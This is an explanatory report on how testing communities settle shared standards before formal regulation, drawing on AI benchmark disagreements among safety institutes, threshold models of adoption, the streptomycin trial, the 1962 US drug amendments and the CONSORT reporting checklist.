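# How evaluation communities form shared standards before formal regulation

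## How a testing practice becomes a shared norm

People who test things, such as statisticians who analyse drug trials or engineers who time computer processors, need to agree on how to test before their results mean much to anyone else. They have often reached that agreement among themselves, years before a legislature or agency got involved. Their shared rules cover what to measure, how to run the test, what to publish and who may check it. Some of these rules later became law, and others lasted without legal force. Testers also wrote and praised many other rules that they then didn't follow.

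The need for such rules is easiest to see where none exist yet. In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that Meta developed and lets anyone download. The institutes used the same public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems), and their technical staff met every week. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes some unanswerable questions, the US institute got a score of 82.7, Singapore's got 77.5 and the UK's got 73.3. The US and UK institutes each gave an uncertainty of less than half a point.

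*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the exercise, traces the gap to the instructions. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time tuning the prompt to this benchmark, while the UK team gave only basic instructions. The teams varied the prompts partly on purpose, to see how much the wording mattered, and neither approach is a mistake. The 82.7 is a better measure of how well the model can read with expert help, while 73.3 is probably closer to how it does when a user simply types a question. There was no rule for which of the two counted as "the SQuAD2.0 score".

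The same teams also disagreed about GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where their first results were more than five points apart. They compared code and output logs and found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. Debugging can't settle the SQuAD2.0 gap the same way, because there is no correct value until testers agree on what they are measuring.

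By 2026 disagreements of this kind had spread beyond grade-school maths. That April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US institute, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found it level with an American model about eight months old, while DeepSeek's own figures showed it level with American models about two months old. The two had mostly chosen different tests. Calculation errors are an unlikely explanation for the gap, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one benchmark. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included tasks that are not public. That is a decent reason to trust its estimate more, but DeepSeek was under no obligation to accept that reasoning.

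### Norms, standards and regulation

A *norm* is a practice that members of a community follow because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone breaks it. The second expectation is easy to overlook. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post by a researcher who came to AI from medicine, describes a hypothetical case in which three clinical laboratories run the same assay on the same blood sample and get different results because nobody had standardised how to read the output. In medicine, the post argues, this would lead to an investigation of every result from those assays. The institutes' discrepancy on GSM8K alarmed nobody. The comparison is slightly unfair to the institutes, which published the problem themselves. Their network has since written guidance on making evaluations comparable, which UK AISI says covers both how testers generate a model's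 outputs and how they score them. Still, the lack of reaction from the wider field is a fair example of what happens without a norm.

A *standard* is a norm written in enough detail that an outsider can check whether someone followed it. "Describe your test settings" is too vague to check, but an outsider can check whether a report states the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a short list of such specific items, with a few more for tests of AI agents. The items were specific enough for the researchers to check them against about 50,000 published combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and at least one item was missing in 96.5% of them.

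*Formal regulation* is a rule made by a legislature or agency and backed by legal penalties. Many official standards are voluntary, so they are not regulation. A *de facto* standard is one people use because everyone else does, like the QWERTY keyboard, while a *de jure* standard is one a recognised body has issued. Standards often have wide use or official backing without the other. For example, CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek on Inspect, a testing toolkit from the UK institute, though no American rule requires it to. A recognised body can also publish a standard that hardly anyone uses.

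*Gatekeepers* can enforce a community's norms without the force of law. They control something evaluators or developers need, such as publication, funding, certification or market access, and can make it conditional on following a norm. For example, a journal editor can't fine researchers but can reject their papers, which may be worse for them.

### Why agreement is a coordination problem

Even if everyone would be better off with comparable results, testers don't just pick a common method. This is mostly because each group has to do the work of switching right away, while the benefit depends on what the others do. A laboratory that switches alone has to rewrite its code, rerun its old tests and explain why its results changed. Its new scores can't be compared with anyone else's, or any longer with its own earlier ones.

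Each group keeps its own way of running tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses in use, a *harness* being the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a tester runs a model. It reports that nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each library worded the prompt differently, and the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference within the noise for such a small test. The libraries differ because their developers wrote them separately, not on principle, and no one has had a strong enough reason to change them.

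The harness matters much more on longer tasks, where the model works as an agent with tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in one harness and 55.4% in another. In the first harness, only 4.9 points separated the best and worst of six leading models. A buyer comparing two developers' published scores on this benchmark could easily mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models.

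Reuel and colleagues call fragmented reporting "a coordination problem". For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they collected, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results diverged by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

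Testers may also disagree about which common rule to adopt, even when they all want one. Epoch AI points out that a simple standard harness suits someone comparing models, while someone asking what AI can do at its best should use the leading commercial products. Both approaches are sensible, but a single rule would not suit both purposes.

Developers may also be tempted to depart from a shared testing practice. Once drivers have settled on one side of the road, nobody gains by using the other, but a developer who quietly picks a harness that favors its model may well gain, and gains most when all its competitors test fairly. An agreement about testing therefore does not always sustain itself, and someone has to check that developers follow it. Among pairs reported by both a developer and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average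 and the developers none. This result is equally consistent with developers hiding their settings and with their not bothering to report them.

### Granovetter's threshold model

Suppose the groups differ in how many others must switch before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the perceived benefits of joining in begin to exceed the perceived costs. Granovetter meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no choice of this kind, including whether to adopt an innovation, and it extends fairly easily to testing methods.

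Suppose 100 testing groups are each deciding whether to adopt a proposed common method. Each group has a threshold, the number of other groups that must adopt the method before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one group at each. The group with threshold 0 adopts regardless of what the others do. The group with threshold 1 then adopts, which makes two adopters, so the group with threshold 2 adopts, and this continues until all 100 have adopted.

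If the group whose threshold was 1 becomes slightly more cautious and its threshold rises to 2, the first group still adopts, but adoption stops there because every other group is waiting for at least two adopters and can see only one. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51 but cuts the number of adopters from 100 to 1.

Let *F(x)* be the share of groups with thresholds at or below *x*, and *r(t)* the share that has adopted by round *t*. Then *r(t+1) = F(r(t))*, and adoption stops when *F(r) = r*. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone to join a community of *N* groups: for every whole number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* groups must have thresholds of *L* or less. The altered example fails at *L* = 1 because only one group has a threshold of 1 or less.

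Even an enthusiastic field may never start adopting a method. If all 100 groups had a threshold of 1, they would be far keener on average than in either example, but none would adopt because each would be waiting for another to go first. An observer who saw one adopter, or none, would naturally conclude that the field disliked the method. Granovetter warns against inferring individual attitudes from collective outcomes in this way.

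The same field can also settle at more than one level of adoption. In the altered example, one adopter and 100 adopters are both stable outcomes, but if anything pushed the count from one to two, the rest would follow. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on segregation gave Granovetter the idea of thresholds, reached this result in a more general treatment, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

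Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and real groups don't have exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model with a little randomness in each decision, so that a group might occasionally adopt early or drop out. The model became much less fragile, and cascades that would have stalled under fixed thresholds often restarted. The drop from 100 adopters to 1 therefore looks like an artefact of perfectly rigid thresholds. But randomness restarts cascades much more effectively in large populations than in small ones. An evaluation community may consist of a few dozen organisations, so a missing early adopter is less likely to be replaced by chance.

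### What a gatekeeper changes

A gatekeeper can make testers willing to adopt a common method when fewer others use it. Suppose a tester gains one unit of value from each other group using the method and loses *c* units by switching. It switches once *c* others have, so its threshold is *c*. If a gatekeeper offers a benefit worth *g* units to those who switch, the threshold falls to *c − g*.

In the stalled field described earlier, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on to 99. If a journal or a funder offers a benefit worth one unit, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on to 98. The first adopter now brings in two more, those three bring in the next two, and eventually all 100 groups use the method. The incentive is tiny compared with most groups' switching costs, some of which are 90 units or more. It is enough because it closes the gap near the bottom of the range, and each round of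 adoption then brings in the next groups.

A gatekeeper does not need power over the whole field to spread a testing method. Suppose each of 100 groups will adopt the method only once 20 others have, so nobody starts. If a funder requires 20 of its grantees to use it, the other 80 groups will adopt it too, but if the funder has only 19 grantees, no other group will follow.

In this example, the gatekeeper could stop enforcing the practice afterwards, since each group would already have switched and would have 99 others to compare itself with. But where a tester or developer would gain by breaking the rule no matter how many others follow it, the norm will probably last only as long as someone checks for compliance.

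### When a norm has stuck

In this report, a norm is established if it meets three criteria, the first of which is wide adherence. *Adherence* means doing what a standard requires, which is much harder than *endorsement*, or saying that one supports it. A list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of adherence, and a count of what people did is much better. There is no exact threshold, but most of those the norm applies to should be following it. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier forms and checklists for documenting AI systems were never widely used, despite the effort put into designing them.

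Breaking the norm must also have visible consequences, such as a rejected paper, a lost certificate or a public correction that colleagues remember. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a note that the agency's scores on one widely used coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and computing budget. The note is honest reporting, but it also shows that evaluators can disclose such differences and keep using their own set-ups without penalty.

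Finally, the practice has to continue without its founders. Many practices depend at first on one energetic statistician or one patient programme manager with a budget. A practice belongs to the community if people still follow it after that person has moved on and newcomers learn it as the normal way to do the work.

The same five questions apply to each of the following cases, which come from clinical trials, software and computer testing, machine learning, and AI safety evaluation. Was the norm prompted by a scandal or just by the nuisance of numbers that nobody could compare? Who wrote it, and did the people who would have to follow it help draft it? Who could enforce it, and what did they control that others needed? How easily could an outsider spot a breach? Did the law later copy the norm, attach penalties to it, replace it, or leave it alone?

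## Randomised trials: from a statisticians' method to a legal requirement

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients by chance either to receive a treatment or to join a *control group*, which receives a different treatment or none, and then compares the results. Since 1962 American law has required companies to back their claims for new drugs with controlled studies, and a randomised trial is the usual way to do it. Statisticians invented the method, but when Congress passed the law, many of the people testing drugs did not use it, and some did not know how.

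### The streptomycin trial

A patient who gets better after taking a drug might have got better anyway. This made treatments for tuberculosis of the lungs especially hard to judge, because even very ill patients often recovered by themselves. Doctors prescribed a gold compound, sanocrysin, for tuberculosis for about a decade from 1925. In 1931 a team in Detroit sorted 24 patients into two matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which would get sanocrysin and which would get injections of distilled water. The patients on water did better, as Yoshioka (1998) recounts in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*.

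In 1946 the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's public funder of medical research, began planning a trial of streptomycin, a new antibiotic that had worked against tuberculosis in guinea pigs. Crofton, a doctor who helped run the trial, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). The 107 patients were aged 15 to 30 and had severe, recent disease in both lungs. Fifty-five got streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 got bed rest alone, which was the standard treatment.

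The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate list of allocations for each sex at each hospital. Each allocation went on a card inside a sealed envelope, with only the hospital's name and a number on the outside. When a doctor proposed a patient, a panel decided whether the patient was eligible, and the central office opened the next envelope only after the panel had accepted the patient. Three specialists graded the chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. Nobody told the patients that they were in a trial.

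After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths in the control group, but a University of York analysis of the trial's data is consistent only with 14. If the drug had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Over the next six months the death counts were much closer, with 8 in the streptomycin group and 9 in the control group by Crofton's count. The treated patients got worse around the time their bacteria became resistant to the drug.

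### Why the envelopes mattered

The random numbers were arguably the less important half of Hill's scheme. Researchers had long used a simpler method called alternation, in which the first patient gets the treatment, the second doesn't, and so on. Hill's 1937 textbook recommended it. In theory, alternation works nearly as well as a random list, because the order in which patients arrive usually has nothing to do with how ill they are.

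With strict alternation, doctors know which treatment the next patient will get, and this can influence whom they admit to the trial. If the drug is next, a doctor who wants it to succeed may decide that a frail patient isn't quite eligible and wait for someone sturdier. A soft-hearted doctor may save the place for the sickest person on the ward. Either way, the groups differ before treatment begins. Something like this may have happened in an MRC trial of a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s. Strict alternation gives groups of nearly equal size, but these were unequal enough for Hill to raise it in an internal report, according to *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers* (Chalmers, 2010).

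*Concealed allocation* means that the people enrolling patients cannot know or predict which group the next patient will join. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that this is separate from producing a random sequence. Chalmers had already pointed out, in *Why transition from alternation to randomisation in clinical trials was made* (1999), that random numbers alone do not protect against bias. If a random list were pinned to the ward noticeboard, the people enrolling patients could cheat as easily as they could with alternation.

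Accounts differ on how far randomisation was a statisticians' method. The historian Harry Marks, in *The Progress of Experiment*, presented the randomised trial as an extension of the statistician R. A. Fisher's ideas about experimental design. Chalmers disputes this, arguing that the aim was a fair comparison, which doctors had sought for centuries, and that alternation stayed the main method until well after the Second World War, even among researchers who knew Fisher's work. On the streptomycin trial, Chalmers seems to have the stronger case. A statistician designed its allocation scheme, but mainly to stop doctors from choosing who got the drug.

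The James Lind Library's *Medical Research Council (1948)* calls the 1948 report of the trial a landmark because it described the precautions in detail. Readers who had never met Hill could judge whether the allocation was fair, and other teams could copy it.

### What scarcity did

Tuberculosis was killing some 25,000 people a year in Britain, and the country was short of dollars. The government bought 50 kg of American streptomycin for $320,000. Most patients would have gone without the drug whatever the MRC did, so the control patients lost nothing by being in the trial, and they got a hospital bed sooner than they otherwise would have.

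Yoshioka points out that this familiar argument justifies having an untreated group but not allocating treatment by lot. The MRC could have picked the most promising patients, or the most desperate. Lots were attractive because they relieved pressure on the clinicians, who could truthfully say that they had not chosen who got the drug. Patients and their doctors flooded the government with requests, the BBC broadcast emergency appeals, and a black market emerged. For most patients, the MRC's research programme was the only hope of getting streptomycin. When one senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC protected the trial by finding a supply outside it rather than making an exception to the admission rules, though this still gave the physician an advantage over other patients.

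The MRC therefore controlled access to streptomycin. American researchers did not, and they struggled to keep control groups going once their patients could get the drug on prescription. The Americans had far more of the drug, and the Veterans Administration alone eventually enrolled over 7,000 patients, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*. Yet *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by Junod, a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the American data as less conclusive.

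### The AMA's seal of acceptance

American doctors had tried to police drugs themselves decades earlier. After failing to get the federal government to evaluate medicines, the American Medical Association (AMA) set up its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Manufacturers paid a fee, and the Council checked each product's ingredients and safety and weeded out exaggerated claims. Drugs that passed could carry the AMA's Seal of Acceptance. Only those drugs could be advertised in the AMA's journal, so a company that ignored the Council lost access to a large audience of doctors.

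The Council could impose a real penalty, but its test of drugs was weak. It wanted clinical studies of whether drugs worked, but it had no money to run them and no authority from the AMA to demand them, so it relied mostly on the opinions of its own expert members. Junod, citing Marks, remarks that the reformers of this period often had aims well beyond what they could achieve experimentally.

The AMA dropped the seal in 1955, around the time it also closed its drug-testing laboratory and stopped inspecting drug plants. Advertising revenue from its journals then soared as they ran more advertisements. Junod reports the money as a consequence and does not call it the motive, but the AMA did have a financial incentive, because it had turned away an advertiser each time the Council rejected a drug. Mintz (1969), writing in *Science*, listed a conflict of interest within the AMA among the issues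 that a dispute over an antibiotic had exposed.

### Who took up the method, and who resisted

The streptomycin trial's method spread quickly among tuberculosis researchers. Crofton recalls that for many who had worked on the trial, randomised trials "became a way of life". He moved to Edinburgh in 1952, and the Scottish tuberculosis doctors there later ran a randomised trial of bed rest, the treatment the 1948 control group had received. They found no evidence that it helped. Crofton lectured on trial methods in Norway in 1957 and later in Poland. From 1957 the MRC also planned cancer trials on the same lines, and *As Depressing As It Was Predictable?* notes that each of its working parties included a statistician.

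Randomisation spread more slowly elsewhere. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. Public money for American medical research was growing fast, but much of it went to individual investigators who designed their own trials, so no central body could insist on a method as the MRC had.

Hill remembered many British doctors rejecting randomisation, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. Part of the difficulty was what a doctor owes a patient. The *British Medical Journal* had praised the new scheme for taking personal responsibility away from the clinician, but a doctor who believed in clinical judgement could easily see that as a fault. Researchers also argued about when it was ethical to give a placebo, an inactive treatment, instead of an existing drug. In the United States, courts had tended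 to treat experiments on patients as malpractice until the mid-1930s. In 1935, Michigan's Supreme Court accepted that medicine needed some experimentation to progress. The most stubborn resistance came from doctors who had watched hundreds of patients recover on a drug and did not see why they needed a trial.

The FDA helped form the standards for drug trials long before it could enforce them. In 1944 its scientists published advice on trial design in the AMA's journal, describing it as "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". The agency could then judge drugs only on safety. But Junod, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, describes an FDA official arguing in the 1950s that a drug was unsafe if no possible benefit offset its dangers. On that reasoning, the FDA was already considering whether some drugs worked.

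### The 1962 amendments

From the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry and its prices. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, and the senators became interested in how that research was done. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later described the usual way of testing a drug. A physician from the company gave a local doctor some samples, and the doctor wrote back that eight patients had tried the drug and "they all got along fine". Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

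The bill might have stalled without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market, but the scandal still ended years of argument over drug law. Congress passed the amendments in October 1962.

Companies now had to show "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. That is not a demanding legal standard, and it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the law was strict because it defined this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The wording was a last-minute compromise, and the industry did not realise how much it had agreed to. A government lawyer saw the significance immediately and remarked that the language "gives us all kinds of power".

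Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled" in the Act. Witnesses had testified that a proper study needed at least a control group, random allocation and steps to reduce bias, but Congress left the details to experts in the field.

### Panalba and the 1970 rules

The amendments also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. There were too many for the agency to review, so in 1966 it contracted the job to the National Academy of Sciences. Thirty expert panels rated the claims made for each drug, and the review eventually led the FDA to remove more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market.

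Panalba, which combined two antibiotics in one capsule, became the test case. The panels found no adequate studies showing that the combination worked as claimed, and one of its ingredients often caused rashes and liver trouble. The manufacturer, Upjohn, fought the ban. Its case appears in Chief Judge Phillips's appeals court opinion in *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). Upjohn pointed out that Panalba and its sister products brought in more than $30 million a year, that some 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba, and that patients had been prescribed over 750 million doses since 1957. It also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials.

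The FDA found only three partly controlled studies of the products. Its commissioner, Herbert Ley, examined one bronchitis study in some detail. It had 143 patients, but one of its tables covered only 123. In that table, 9 of the 60 patients on Upjohn's combination were having their first attack of bronchitis, compared with 3 of the 63 on the comparison drug. First attacks probably clear up more easily, which would have favoured the combination. The paper also did not make clear how patients were allocated, leaving the kind of doubt that Hill's envelopes were meant to prevent.

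Phillips and the other judges sided with the FDA. They held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence, and that Upjohn had no right to a full hearing unless it could first point to proper studies. In discussing the value of popular treatments, Phillips quoted Hill's warning that in medicine there is "no magical safety in numbers".

In September 1969, on the day it published its final Panalba order, the FDA published rules that defined the phrase from the Act. Junod credits the first draft to William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University. A study needed a written plan with a clear objective, a way of assigning patients to groups "without bias", steps to keep bias out of the observations, and a precise description of the control group. A company that wanted a hearing had to have positive results from at least two studies. Drug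 manufacturers objected that the FDA had not given them proper notice, and a federal court in Delaware agreed in January 1970. The FDA reissued the rules that May.

### Had the norm settled before the law?

The FDA described its principles as "recognized by the scientific community", and the current regulation, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, still uses those words. This is a fair description of what experts thought. Upjohn had no quantitative evaluations that were good enough, but even its medical spokesman agreed that such evaluations should be done and that there had been a trend towards them for 10 or 15 years.

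The 1962 standard for drug trials went beyond existing practice. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972 and later directed its Office of Medical Policy, calls it "a revolutionary requirement" in an account published by the FDA. He called most of the older studies in the agency's files "inadequate beyond belief", and recalled that even in the 1960s and early 1970s companies often submitted trials with no protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. According to Quality Digest, he also thinks most people did not know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one.

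Temple worked for the agency that gets the credit for the improvement, so it is reasonable to discount his account somewhat. But Lasagna's testimony, which came before the law, supports the same conclusion. By the end of 1971 the FDA had also dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and found no company whose data justified one. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency began with the drugs the panels had rated ineffective, and many of the studies predated the requirement.

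Congress and the FDA appear to have taken a standard that experts endorsed and imposed it on companies that mostly hadn't followed it. The legal version was looser. The 1969 rules did not strictly require randomisation, since a company could compare its patients with records of earlier ones if the disease had a predictable course. The rules also described double blinding, in which neither patient nor observer knows who got the drug, as something that "may or may not be desirable".

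Adherence improved once a bad trial could keep a drug off the market. In the late 1970s the FDA worked with outside advisers and industry on nearly 30 guidelines for testing particular classes of drug, and in 1978 trial specialists founded the Society for Clinical Trials. Temple remembers that "everyone" came to believe a trial should have a real hypothesis and a plan of analysis. But the FDA had power only over the evidence that companies filed with it. Researchers could still publish a trial in a medical journal without saying how patients had been allocated to treatments, and journal editors and trial specialists later tried to fix this with a reporting checklist.

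## CONSORT: a reporting checklist written by two rival groups

In the 1980s medical researchers were writing more and more *systematic reviews*, in which they collect the trials of a treatment and judge how far to trust each one. Reviewers need to know what the investigators did, but the published papers often left this out. Years later, many still did. *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) cites a review of 122 trials of a common class of antidepressants in which only one paper described its randomisation adequately. Some of the other 121 trials were probably sound, but readers couldn't tell which ones from the published papers.

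CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist of what a paper on a randomised trial should contain. Trial specialists and journal editors published it in 1996. No law required anyone to use it, but hundreds of journals have since endorsed it.

### How much concealment mattered

A detail missing from a paper matters little if it has no bearing on the result. In *Empirical evidence of bias*, Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995) tested whether concealed allocation affected trial results. They took 33 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials of similar treatments) from a database on pregnancy and childbirth. The meta-analyses covered 250 trials and 62,091 participants. Each included at least one trial with well-concealed allocation and at least one without, so the researchers could compare trials of much the same treatment.

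Schulz read all 250 papers and graded their methods without looking at the results. The concealment was adequate in 79 trials, for instance because a central office made the allocations. It was plainly inadequate in 21, often because the investigators had used alternation or dates of birth. The other 150 papers did not give enough information to tell.

The comparison used odds ratios. Here an odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. Odds ratios were on average 41% lower in the inadequately concealed trials than in the well-concealed ones, and 30% lower in trials where concealment was unclear. If 200 of every 1,000 untreated patients have a bad outcome and the treatment has no effect, an exaggeration of 41% would make it look as if only 129 of every 1,000 treated patients had one.

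The comparison was observational, and badly concealed trials had other faults too. According to the full analysis in Schulz's PhD thesis, 73% of the well-concealed trials were double-blind, compared with only 14% of the inadequately concealed ones. The effect also varied. In 6 of the 33 meta-analyses, the treatment looked worse in trials with unclear concealment than in well-concealed ones. But the 30% figure allows for differences in blinding, and it was more useful to journal editors because it meant that papers with no clear account of allocation had, on average, results that looked too good.

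Schulz also collected doctors' accounts of getting round the allocation. *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (1995) describes more than 20 workshops at which young doctors were asked whether they had ever worked out an allocation in advance, or seen someone do it. Once promised anonymity, more than half the participants at each workshop described at least one case. Some had checked a list pinned to a noticeboard before enrolling a patient. Others had held envelopes up to a light bulb, or taken thicker ones to a brighter lamp in the radiology department. One doctor found a colleague searching the chief investigator's files for the list and, impressed by the colleague's diligence, helped. These accounts can't show what share of trials went wrong, because many of the doctors had worked on several, but the practice was clearly not rare.

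### Two groups and an unpopular article

In 1993 a group of researchers and editors met in Ottawa to design a scale for scoring the quality of trials. Early in the meeting Tom Chalmers (not Iain Chalmers) argued that bad reporting undermined any such score. In their account of the checklist's origins, *The CONSORT 2025 statement*, Moher and Chan recall that the papers were so poor that "meaningful assessment was virtually impossible". The group dropped the scale and wrote a list of 32 things that authors should report, which they called SORT, for Standards of Reporting Trials.

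Another group, named after Asilomar in California, was working independently on the same problem, so the two became rivals largely by accident. Both published their proposals in December 1994, SORT in *JAMA* and Asilomar in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015) reports that their lists overlapped a good deal but differed in emphasis.

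*JAMA* then tested SORT on a real paper, publishing *Randomized controlled trial of 3 vs 10 days of trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole*, by Williams, Holleman and colleagues (1995), in April 1995. The trial compared two lengths of antibiotic treatment for sinusitis. Every item on the SORT list became a heading with its own short section. Most people thought the format failed because it made the article longer and harder to read. Altman (2015), in *Making research articles fit for purpose*, considers this a little unfair, since some of the complaints were more about the items on the list than the headings. Still, CONSORT suggested only a few subheadings and otherwise let investigators put the information wherever it fitted. *PLoS Clinical Trials* tried a format much like SORT's in 2006 and 2007, with fewer headings.

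Drummond Rennie, *JAMA*'s deputy editor, asked readers for their views on the experiment and suggested that the two groups combine their lists. With two lists in circulation, an author rejected by one journal might have had to rewrite the paper to suit the next. Representatives of both groups met in Chicago. Most accounts date the meeting to 1995, but Altman and Simera date it to 1996. *JAMA* published the merged statement in August 1996.

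Rennie and Richard Horton of *The Lancet* helped write CONSORT, so some of its authors could also refuse to publish papers that did not follow it. Another author, D. L. Simel, had experienced writing under 32 headings as a co-author of the sinusitis article.

### What went on the list

The 1996 checklist had 21 items. Under the group's rule, as Moher, Schulz and Altman state it in the 2001 revision, an item belonged on the list if evidence linked its omission to biased results or if readers could not judge the trial without it. Allocation concealment qualified because of the Schulz study. Many other items had no such study behind them, and Altman (1996) acknowledged in *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials* that the recommendations followed evidence where there was some, "with common sense dictating the remainder".

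CONSORT is therefore a minimum reporting list. Authors can report more, but a paper that lacks an item is incomplete. To keep the list short, the group decided in 2001 to leave out ethical approval, sources of funding and the trial's registration number, even though it thought all of these might be highly desirable. Altman and Simera count the restriction to essentials among the reasons for CONSORT's success. That is plausible, since each extra item makes more work for authors and editors, but Altman had helped to lead the project from the start and so was not a neutral judge.

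Above all, authors could no longer, as Altman put it, hide their procedures behind the single word "randomised". They had to describe how they had drawn up the allocation list and kept it secret, and to say if they had actually used alternation.

CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which since 2001 has shown patients' progress through four stages: enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. In an invented trial of a migraine tablet, the investigators assess 600 people and exclude 200, of whom 140 don't meet the entry criteria and 60 decline to take part. They randomise the remaining 400.

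| | Tablet | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 200 | 200 |
| Received the assigned treatment | 194 | 197 |
| Lost to follow-up | 30 | 10 |
| Included in the analysis | 170 | 190 |

Suppose that 102 of the 170 patients on the tablet improve, and 95 of the 190 on placebo. The paper can report improvement in 60% of one group and 50% of the other, so the drug looks useful. The diagram shows that three times as many people went missing from the tablet group as from the placebo group, perhaps because the tablet made them ill. If none of the missing patients improved, the rates fall to 51% (102 of 200) and 47.5% (95 of 200), and most of the benefit disappears. The diagram doesn't show what happened to the missing patients, but without it the reader might never learn that 40 people were missing.

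*Intention-to-treat* analysis guards against this problem by counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Schulz had wanted to grade the 250 trials on this as well, but gave up because the papers were too vague. In the thesis, 53% of the well-concealed trials appeared to have excluded nobody after allocation, compared with 76% of the inadequately concealed ones. Careless investigators are unlikely to have been better at keeping their patients, and probably just didn't mention the ones they had lost.

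### Did reporting improve?

By 2001 more and more journals were endorsing CONSORT, but Egger, Jüni and Bartlett (2001) noted in *Value of Flow Diagrams in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials* that it was unclear whether the checklist had improved anything. An early study of three journals that had begun to require CONSORT compared the trials they published in 1994, before it existed, with those they published in 1998. The share that did not report allocation concealment clearly fell from 61% (43 of 71) to 39% (30 of 77). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 22 percentage points is 6 to 38, so the true improvement could have been quite small or very large.

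Some of that improvement might have happened without CONSORT. The Schulz study came out between the two dates and gave any investigator who read it a good reason to describe concealment properly. The 39% is also discouraging, because these journals required authors to use CONSORT and still published 30 papers that were unclear on one of its best-supported items.

The largest body of evidence comes from a systematic review for Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical research. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarise it in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and examined 27 measures of complete reporting, most of them single checklist items. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of the 27 measures.

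Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers had chosen. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would. The ratio was 1.59 for describing how the investigators generated the random sequence and 1.61 for describing how they chose the sample size. Endorsing journals also had better total scores across the checklist. The fifth difference, in giving a proper scientific rationale in the introduction, had a ratio of just 1.07 and was no longer significant when the reviewers dropped evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement. The ratio for describing the treatment itself was exactly 1.

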